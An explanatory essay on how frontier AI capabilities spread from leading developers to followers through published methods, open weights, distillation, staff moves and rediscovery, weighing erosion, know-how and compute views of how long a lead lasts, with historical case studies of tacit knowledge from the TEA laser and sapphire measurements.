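# How quickly frontier AI capabilities spread through imitation, distillation and tacit knowledge

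## How an AI capability passes from one developer to another

The frontier of AI is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. One developer sets it, and others usually reach the same level within months. At the start of September 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, and it matched Fable 5.1's score on an index for comparing models from different years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 64 days between the two releases.

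Anthropic was the leader here and Moonshot the follower. Claude is a closed model, which means people can use it through Anthropic's service or other companies' cloud platforms but cannot download its trained parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a given score and a follower's model that matches it, which in this case was 64 days.

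That number depends on which dates one chooses. Raschka counts from the public release of the leader's model to the day the follower's weights can be downloaded. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, and Moonshot had already offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for twelve days before the weights became available. The number also depends on whether one measures the lag at release or today. On 3 December Kimi still led the open-weight models, but the level it had reached was by then 93 days old. The research group Epoch AI uses a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It finds that open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026.

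The spread of a capability is usually called diffusion. The term covers two processes: (1) other developers become able to build a model with the capability, and (2) more people become able to use it. A Claude subscriber can use a frontier model on the day it appears without being any closer to building one. Lags between developers are delays in the first process.

### From raw text to a finished model

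A language model is a computer program built around a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the program predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. To train a model, a developer needs data, a method, people who can make the method work, and compute (the amount of computation available for experiments, training and running models).

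The big companies publish few details, and the fullest descriptions come from smaller projects that publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

Pre-training comes first and gives a model most of its knowledge and its command of language. The largest K2-Horizon model, with about 379 billion weights, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, much of it machine-written. Pre-training uses more compute than any other stage, and a mistake could waste much of it, so the K2 Team ran small experiments beforehand to decide which mix of data to use and how strongly each step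 should change the weights. The Olmo group likewise worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to one of 32 billion. Both projects follow pre-training with a shorter stage, mid-training, on more carefully chosen data and longer documents.

Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. The model learns partly by imitating demonstrations of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks itself and the training procedure rewards success. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate specialists, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. Each specialist acted in an environment such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sealed-off computer. A program scored the results, and training strengthened whatever had worked. The team then merged the five sets of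 weights into one, which took a few minutes, and used a last round of demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

Post-training alone can improve a model. On its Kimi site, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training compute and reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks rose from about 56% to 61%.

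Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, with about 47 days for pre-training and mid-training and nine for post-training. At two dollars per chip-hour, this cost $2.75 million. That figure covers training the model once with a finished recipe and excludes the research that produced the recipe. The model is also far smaller than those at the frontier. Companies spend more on research than on the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments, even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese followers that might have hoped to skip the experiments by copying.

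A developer can keep details of each stage secret. In pre-training, these are the data sources, the filtering, the proportions of the mix, and the small experiments that justified those choices. In post-training, they are the practice tasks, the programs that grade them, and the demonstrations. The developer can also keep private how much compute it used and how it divided that compute. In its announcement, Moonshot names the parts of its system that it improved, including the scheduling of practice runs and the quality checks on environments. A competitor can learn from such a list where to look, but still has to build the improvements itself.

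*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to the new criteria and newly added companies in the 2025 edition, but some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Releasing a model's weights doesn't imply openness about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30.

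A company that sells access to a model cannot hide how the model behaves, because anyone with an account can question it and study the answers.

### The routes, and what each one carries

A capability can reach another developer through published papers, released weights, model outputs that a rival uses for training, people who change employers, theft, or independent rediscovery once others know it is possible. These routes can transfer a recipe, which is a description of how to do something, or an artifact, which is a finished product such as a set of weights or a program. They can also transfer a model's behaviour or a person's skill without either one.

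The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge helps identify what gets left behind. Explicit knowledge is what someone can write down for a stranger to use, such as a formula or a table of settings. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot.

Developers reuse methods and designs published in papers. The K2 Team used the basic dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models for three of its own models, and its two largest designs followed a published DeepSeek method for dividing a network into specialised parts. But papers leave out data and the experience of making a method work. Ettinger and colleagues report that they had to run repeated experiments to find the best settings for a given base model because the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is still undeveloped. They can publish those settings, but a developer with a different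 base model has to search again, and the judgement about which values to try, or whether to rescue a failing run, is mostly tacit.

*K2-Horizon* describes a training failure and a fix of the kind that papers seldom report. When the team applied its mathematics training to the smallest model, the model's answers lost their variety and learning broke down. Alternating rounds of mathematics and programming got around the problem. A developer following a paper that left this out would run into the same breakdown without warning.

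Released weights are a very complete artifact, since whoever downloads them can run the model, alter it and train it further without knowing how to make one. Developers usually keep the training recipe to themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A smaller class of fully open models, including Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, also comes with published data, code and intermediate versions. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 were public, so another developer with enough compute could have started from them and tried to produce something like K3.1 Pro. However, the weights did not contain Moonshot's practice environments for hundreds of domains.

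Distillation transfers a model's behaviour without transferring its weights, data or training method. A developer puts many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate the answers. This can take a modest amount of text. Epoch AI estimates about 4 billion tokens for distilling R1, a DeepSeek model that reasons through a problem before answering. That is less than a thousandth of the amount used to pre-train the Olmo model, though the students in such cases have already been pre-trained. Epoch AI, following the analyst Nathan Lambert, also argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower would probably still have to build the environments and do that training itself.

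Much distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says. The owner of the teacher model can see the probability it gave to every possible next token, while a customer typically sees only the text. The dispute is about rivals who train on a closed model's answers in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It also calls distillation legitimate in itself, but names six Chinese companies and alleges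 that distillation forms the core of their strategy. These claims are detailed, but they remain allegations, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and the agencies belong to a government that treats AI as a contest with China.

Researchers who change employers take their skills and what they remember of their former employer's methods with them. Tacit knowledge is most likely to spread this way. The code, data and compute stay behind, as do the colleagues who understood other parts of the system. Gossip between researchers conveys less, but it can hint that an approach works. Knowledge can also pass from followers to leaders by either route. Epoch AI points to people who left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral AI, but also to moves in the other direction, which pay helps to explain. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared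 with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Theft can give a rival either a finished model or the knowledge of how to build one. A rival that stole a model's weights could run and retrain it, much like someone who downloaded an open-weight model, but would still lack the original developer's data and people. Internal code, logs and notes might be worth more in the long run because they would include the failed attempts that papers leave out. Distillation differs from theft, even when it breaks a contract, because the rival never holds the weights.

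In the last route, developers learn little more than that something can be done. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954 and a second runner did so the following month. Once one company has shown that an approach works, others can justify spending heavily on it, and they know roughly what success looks like. In one of Epoch AI's two examples, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. In the other, several developers followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, with their own within months, some of them using several times less training compute.

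A short lag is weak evidence of copying, because two groups that start from the same published work can arrive at the same idea independently. A capability can also spread by several routes at once. DeepSeek's R1, one of the models that followed o1, can be read as a rediscovery, but the American agencies allege that DeepSeek trained R1 and a sister model on the outputs of American models. The agencies include GPT-5 among those models, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared, so that part of the allegation can only apply to later versions.

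Kimi K3.1 Pro raises the same difficulty. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. K3.1 Pro went on to match a later model in the same series as Fable 5. Moonshot credits reinforcement learning for the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different stages of training.

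## Three views on how long a lead lasts

People who agree about these routes still disagree about how long a lead lasts. Some expect any lead to disappear within months, because competitors can see what the leader achieved, buy access to its models and hire the people who did the work (the erosion view). Others think that training a large model takes unwritten know-how that rivals need a long time to build up (the know-how view). A third group looks mainly at compute and expects the developer with the most of it to stay ahead, whatever its rivals learn (the compute view). Many people hold a mixture of these views.

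### Leads erode fast

On the erosion view, a leader cannot avoid helping its competitors. Releasing a model shows them that the result is possible, which spares them most of the search. They can also study the outputs the leader sells or train on them, and staff who leave take what they know to other companies. If all this is right, a follower needs less money and time than the leader did, and the lead lasts only as long as that shorter development takes.

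Economists have studied the same question for ordinary products. Edwin Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a study he published with Schwartz and Wagner in 1981, the first to measure the cost of imitation. They used data from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms on 48 new products to compare what each cost the innovator with what it cost a rival to imitate it legally. The costs covered everything from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing. On average the imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. These figures came from actual imitations for 34 products and from the innovating firm's estimates for the other 14.

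Imitators saved about a third, which is well short of "most of the search". This may be partly because they still had to pay for a factory and a sales campaign, and knowing that a product works doesn't make those cheaper. The savings also varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. Patents gave less protection than one might expect. Within four years, 60% of the successful patented products had imitators, and the firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%.

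Mansfield then looked at how soon rivals find out about a firm's new technology, in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Data from 100 American firms showed that rivals usually knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They knew within about a year how a new one worked in detail.

Together, the two studies show how a rival's lag can be much shorter than the time it takes to imitate. Suppose a leader needs three years to develop a product, and a rival hears of the project after 15 months. If the rival starts at once and takes 70% as long as the leader, it finishes about four months after the leader, compared with 25 months if it waits for the launch.

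AI projects are shorter, which leaves less time for leaks. If a model takes a year to develop and the news takes a year to get out, the follower starts at the launch and finishes about eight months later. Open-weight models have lately trailed by only about four months. So either AI secrets leak faster than industrial secrets did in the 1980s, or copying takes less time, or followers are already working on the same idea when the leader's model comes out.

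Other estimates suggest slower spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how ideas spread between American firms, and puts the typical lag at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only once someone has built on an idea and written about it, which can be long after they first heard of it.

There are good reasons to think that AI secrets leak quickly. In July 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left it for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder within a year to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly to rejoin OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as a single ecosystem that hires from the same small pool of researchers. The companies also invest in one another and rent from the same cloud providers.

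People can pass on unpublished ideas without changing jobs. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster and entrepreneur Shawn Wang said these ideas get out at San Francisco parties. Researchers who once studied or worked together meet and talk, and California does not enforce contracts that would stop them from joining a competitor. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, likewise writes that Silicon Valley accepts that people chat with friends after work about their models' latest technical secrets. He thinks Chinese companies share even more, because they deliberately build on one another's innovations.

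This habit is older than AI. Von Hippel observed in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that engineers often need unpublished know-how, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors. Some AI secrets are small enough to pass on in a conversation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot.

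### Know-how protects the leader

Dhavala (2026), in *Science Moves. Engineering Compounds*, accepts that scientific ideas spread quickly. Before the paper on a new result came out, Dhavala gave Claude Fable 5 the published code and had it work out the likely theory behind it. But a few lines of code are useful only to someone who can run the rest of the system, and Dhavala argues that this engineering skill spreads much more slowly. It means being able to train reliably on thousands of chips, recover from failures, and foresee where a system will break under load.

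Supporters of the know-how view argue that people acquire such skills by running large systems and making mistakes. Companies rarely publish their mistakes, and each employee knows only part of the system. A follower that has read every paper and hired a few experts therefore still has to repeat much of that learning, while the leader keeps learning too.

Dhavala answers the objection that AI now writes most of the code by arguing that this makes judgement more valuable, because once everyone can build a prototype in minutes, the hard part is knowing what to build and how to make it work at scale. This is convincing as long as the judgement stays with people, but it would be much less so if a follower could rent a model that had the judgement too.

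Wang thinks that although ideas leak at parties, know-how stays within the company. Schneider asked him what a government would gain by stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 and reading the company's emails for a few months. Wang answered that it would still lack the infrastructure and the "hard-won expertise" of managing huge clusters of chips, some of it specific to the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. His co-host Alessio Fanelli compared this to the Soviet chip industry, which could copy a finished product but not the process behind it, and soon fell behind again.

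Fanelli's examples from AI are mixed on whether people who leave a lab can match its models elsewhere. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, but at the time of the interview he judged that their models had matched GPT-3.5 and not GPT-4. Mistral's team included people who had worked on Meta's Llama models, and he rated its model better than Meta's for its size. What people can take with them seems to depend on what they worked on.

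Such judgements can become outdated. Wang also said in the interview that no open model came close to the original GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, and that the gap was widening. That gap has since shrunk to a few months. Know-how may well have delayed the followers, but it did not stop them from narrowing the gap.

The 1981 study contains some of the best evidence for the know-how view. For about one in seven of the products, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation. Mansfield reports that in many of these cases the innovator knew more because it had long experience developing and making related products. Patents did not reveal that experience. For two other products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret. Know-how could protect an innovator completely, at least for a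 time, but it did so for only a minority of products.

Economists also explain why some followers cannot use what leaks. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They draw a parallel with individual learning, citing an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much better than students who were new to programming.

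A firm's research therefore produces new knowledge and also makes the firm better at learning from others. The harder outside knowledge is to learn, the more research of its own a firm needs to use it. This may be part of why MiniMax and Zhipu AI still run so many experiments.

Cohen and Levinthal think a company can gain only limited absorptive capacity by hiring. New technical staff take considerable time to become useful because they first have to learn the firm's own systems and routines, and much of that knowledge is tacit. Money is even less help to a firm that has stayed out of a fast-moving field for too long. Such a firm may not notice a new opportunity, and if it does, catching up costs more than it would have earlier. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

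Applied to AI, the theory is more useful for predicting who can follow than how long they will take. A company that has trained large models for years may need only a hint, while a newcomer with the same hint and plenty of money could struggle for a long time. The theory is therefore compatible with short lags if the followers are already skilled, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are.

Leading labs can lose know-how too. Axios points out that frequent departures interrupt projects and break up teams that have learned to work together. When a group leaves, its old employer may lose more than its new one gains.

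### Compute decides

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anson Ho of Epoch AI asks whether developers can make up for having so much less compute by using it more efficiently. He says they could innovate faster than the leaders, replicate the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models, for example by training on their outputs. Only innovating faster could put them ahead, since the other two mainly help them catch up.

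Ho argues that a method narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If a new technique halves the compute that everyone needs, a developer with ten times a follower's compute still has ten times as much. He then checks each method against this condition.

A shortage of compute can encourage innovation. DeepSeek has invented widely noticed techniques, and a developer with small training runs can take more risks on unproven ideas because it loses less when one fails. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some ideas bring larger savings to developers with more compute. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. He concludes that leaders probably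 have the advantage in innovation.

Replication helps followers, but leaders copy as well, especially when the follower publishes its weights. Replication also takes time. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on its release day would have to train its own, which Ho supposes might take three months. (Kimi K3.1 Pro took only 64 days to match Fable 5.1, so Moonshot had probably started before Fable 5.1 came out.) Ho also cites an estimate from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms in similar fields raise their research spending by 10%. He admits that the estimate is not directly comparable, but it doesn't suggest an effect large enough to cancel a tenfold difference.

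Using the leaders' models comes closest to meeting the condition. Ho tentatively guesses that it makes the gap several times smaller but does not close it.

Ho concludes that followers probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though a big algorithmic breakthrough could change that. If he is right, the gap in capabilities has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute has. The steady compute gap is the weakest part of his argument, because he has no good data on total compute budgets over time, and his figures for training compute show the gap growing somewhat.

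A gap in compute is also different from a lag in months, because the lag depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is compute multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. If the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow by a factor of G each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log R / log G years. With a tenfold gap and tenfold yearly growth, the lag is one year. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the same gap gives a lag of six months. Improvements that help everyone equally therefore shorten the lag, even though they leave Ho's tenfold gap unchanged.

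The formula can also convert a lag into a compute advantage. Assuming effective compute grows tenfold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to an advantage of only about 2.2 times. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to use it between four and five times as efficiently to stay that close. A short lag can therefore coexist with a very large difference in spending.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much compute and technique each contribute. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted this equation:

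log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. The period effect captures progress shared across the field, the developer effect captures whatever makes one company consistently better than others with the same compute, and the remainder is specific to each model. Under the equation, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. For instance, the period effect of 0.69 between the earliest and latest models was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute.

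Scale mattered most at the frontier, where it accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These were the best models in the earliest and latest periods. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times more compute than Llama 2, and that increase alone was more than enough to explain the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

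Technique mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell about fiftyfold, with shared progress and company-specific technique contributing about equally. Nvidia and Microsoft, the two most efficient developers, got as much from their compute as a typical small developer would have got from about 60 times more. For DeepSeek, the figure was only 2.3. Company-specific technique therefore helps mainly to make cheap models good.

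Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as those at the 10th percentile would have done with 41 times more compute. Some of this gap reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for a different purpose may do badly on this test. But the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company has a recipe it can apply at will. If a company's own teams cannot consistently reproduce their best results, those results must depend partly on know-how specific to particular projects, or on luck.

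The study has several weaknesses as a test of the three views:

- It leaves out reasoning models, because there were no data on the compute they use while answering. These are the models on which the competition now centres.
- The estimates for the leaders themselves are very imprecise. OpenAI and Anthropic both appear more efficient than small developers, but the uncertainty is so large that they may have no advantage at all.
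- The developer effect includes the use of teacher models. Some of the "secret sauce" could therefore be distillation, which is a way of following.
- OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a dataset in which Llama 2 is the best model of that period evidently lacks the original GPT-4. The 5,000-fold increase probably overstates how fast compute grew at the real frontier.

A deeper problem is that the equation attributes all the gains from a larger training run to compute, including those that depend on the skill to carry it out. On the know-how view, a company without that skill could not have turned 5,000 times more compute into a better model. The data cannot separate the effects of compute and skill because they include only runs that worked well enough to release.

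The compute view supports export controls on chips. After DeepSeek's releases showed how good a Chinese follower could be, Amodei argued that these controls had become even more important, as ChinaTalk reports. Someone who also believes that secrets are easy to steal can consistently argue this, because chips are harder to steal than a few lines of code. But Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from the controls.

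### Where the views part

The most obvious test of the three views is the length of the lag. On the erosion view, it should remain a matter of months, even for followers with far fewer resources. On the know-how view, it should depend on experience. Practised developers would follow more quickly than newcomers, and everyone would take longest when the leader introduces a new kind of training. On the compute view, the lag should move with the compute gap, and grow if leaders build data centres that followers cannot match. A steady lag of a few months is consistent with either fast erosion or an unchanged compute gap, so it doesn't settle which view is right. Lambert was surprised that open models had stayed so close, given how much more the leading American companies can spend. He wonders whether this is because each further gain in performance takes a multiple of the compute, so that a large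 advantage in spending produces only a small advantage in scores.

The three views also disagree about how much of a model's capability can be copied from its outputs. If leads erode because followers can buy those outputs, a student trained on them should become good at the same things as its teacher, including tasks that the copied answers did not cover. If leads depend on know-how, the student should do well on tasks close to those answers and noticeably worse on others. On the compute view, what matters is how much compute the outputs save. A threefold saving would help a follower a great deal but still leave it behind a leader with ten times as much compute.

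The views also differ on how long know-how takes to rebuild. On the erosion view, a few well-chosen hires and some months of work should be enough. On the know-how view, it takes much longer because whole teams have to learn together. On the compute view, the time depends on how many experiments a developer can run, so more chips would shorten it.

Followers can also buy some know-how. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market for the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new ones, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. This supports the erosion view, but Lambert expects followers to have more trouble with specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are more private than computer code.

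The views also differ on what would happen if leaders kept their best models to themselves and used them to speed up research. On the erosion view, the lag should grow somewhat because followers would lose access to the models' outputs, though ideas would still spread through staff and rumours. On the know-how view, secrecy should change less, because the most valuable knowledge was never for sale. Faster research could have a larger effect than secrecy. Ho points out that companies at the frontier can run more of the best AI systems to improve their own methods, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

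## Laser and sapphire experiments that papers alone could not reproduce

The know-how view rests on an idea that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in the 1960s as "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells his main example, in which most people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but cannot say how they do it. A witness can build a likeness for the police by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a stock of drawings, but only because they can already match each drawing against the face they remember.

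Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that Polanyi's sentence leaves it unclear whether people can never put such knowledge into words or just cannot express all of it at once. The difference matters to anyone trying to copy a rival's work, because one frank conversation may be enough if the rival could explain but hasn't, while a follower whose rival cannot explain has to learn by practice, however helpful the rival is.

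### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. These lasers draw their energy from an electric discharge, which at high pressure tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas. Early in 1970, when nobody else had got much past half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure. It used pulses too short for a spark to form, and sent the discharge across the laser's axis to keep the voltage manageable. People called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". The laboratory had had one running since early 1968 but had kept it secret.

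The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how laboratories learned to copy the TEA laser. The laser was a good subject because anyone could tell whether a laboratory had succeeded, since a working one could make the wall smoke. Money was not much of an obstacle, as the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

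In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. He gave the laboratories invented names, including "Origin" for the Canadian inventors and "Grimbledon" for the British defence laboratory.

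A journal rejected Origin's first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting, so most British researchers heard about the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A full article followed in June, and papers citing it then appeared at a rate of about thirteen every three months. Several of the researchers Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with the help of unpublished drafts and internal reports.

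Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. In person, some scientists answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, which revealed little to visitors who did not know what to ask. The British universities saw one another as rivals, and when Collins told them who else was working on the laser, none of them contacted the others. Most of the help within Britain came from Grimbledon, which was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others.

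Other details were missing from the papers because the experts themselves did not know they mattered. Collins gives the best-known example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needs a large capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and the wire from it to the upper electrode has to be short. A long wire has too much inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser won't fire. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Visitors to a working laser would copy the hosts' metal frame, which held the capacitor up near the electrode, often without knowing why it helped.

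Experts could also insist on things that did not matter. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that if the laboratories had talked to each other, it would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

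Collins identified twelve transfers of know-how that led to early TEA lasers. In four of them, someone spent a long period at the other laboratory, for example as a student or visiting fellow. The rest relied on visits and telephone calls. Most of the people involved already had some connection, in one case because someone had been best man at a wedding. Every laboratory that taught others had a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed.

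Contact did not guarantee success, and many groups failed after a visit and had to call or visit again. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to fire and gave up. Another laboratory bought a commercial model after its own attempt failed. According to Thornton, even a scientist who had already built one working TEA laser had trouble building a second. Teaching others was also a burden on the leader. One of the inventors said that requests for talks and appearances had stopped his development work for a year, in which he travelled 86,000 miles.

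### The sapphire measurements

The sapphire measurement took much longer to reproduce. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes how Western physicists tried to match the quality factor, or Q, that Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had measured in sapphire crystals. The higher a crystal's Q, the more slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors because it would reduce noise in the instruments.

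Q equals π times the frequency of the vibration times how long the vibration takes to fall to about 37% of its original strength. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. The Moscow group reported Q values of up to 400 million, which means the vibration took about 53 minutes to fall that far. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia had never got above about 50 million, which corresponds to less than seven minutes.

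To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. Energy can leak away through the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air, and every leak makes the result too low. Few errors make it too high, so the Moscow figures were hard to explain as a mistake. Some Western scientists still doubted them. Others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals developed for the military, and the Russians did not correct them.

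In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow, but they did not get a high reading in either place. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it without getting a reading above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. Having watched him work, the Glasgow group still believed him.

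Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. After a week with 90 hours in the laboratory, the group measured a Q above 100 million, the first time anyone had done so in the West. They got a similar result with American sapphire, so the high Q did not depend on the Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

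The Glasgow group had learned several things from watching:

- Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he accepted a reading as final. The Glasgow group had been tempted to accept one after a morning.
- He pumped the air out for about half as long as they did, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. This let him fit in many more attempts.
- He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.
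- He used fine Chinese silk where they had used steel piano wire.
- He greased the thread with lard, or by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied this and discovered that some people's skin grease worked better than others'.

Some of this was already in a book that the Moscow group published in English in 1985. It recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. It also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take that for a simplified diagram. The book did not make clear how much grease to use, or how far success depended on such details. A Glasgow physicist told Collins that only experience let him judge the amount from the faint band of grease on the crystal.

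Collins thinks papers could convey much better how difficult an experiment is. Scientists could report how many months and attempts a result first took them, and how many it still takes. A reader who learns that the experts needed 165 attempts (his invented example) would know not to give up after ten. Journals could easily adopt this practice, though he admits that scientists might see it as a confession of weakness.

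### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. He later wrote, in a reply to reviewers titled *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, that all his earlier work had mixed them up. Each kind should delay a follower in a different way.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. People may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that someone else needs to hear it. Checkhov's shorter pumping time seems a clear example, since he could have explained it in a sentence. This kind of barrier should fall suddenly once the right people talk, and hiring one of them might be enough. A leader can prolong it through secrecy. It should also weaken as a field matures and authors learn what to include. Collins mentions an unusually detailed article on building a TEA laser, with scale drawings and part numbers,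 but the first laboratory to try it still began by telephoning the authors.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering along a curve whose radius is proportional to the squared speed divided by the tipping angle. Nobody can ride by calculating this, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. Explanations therefore help a human follower much less than practice does, and practice takes time even if the leader hides nothing. The delay should shrink when someone builds a machine that does the job.

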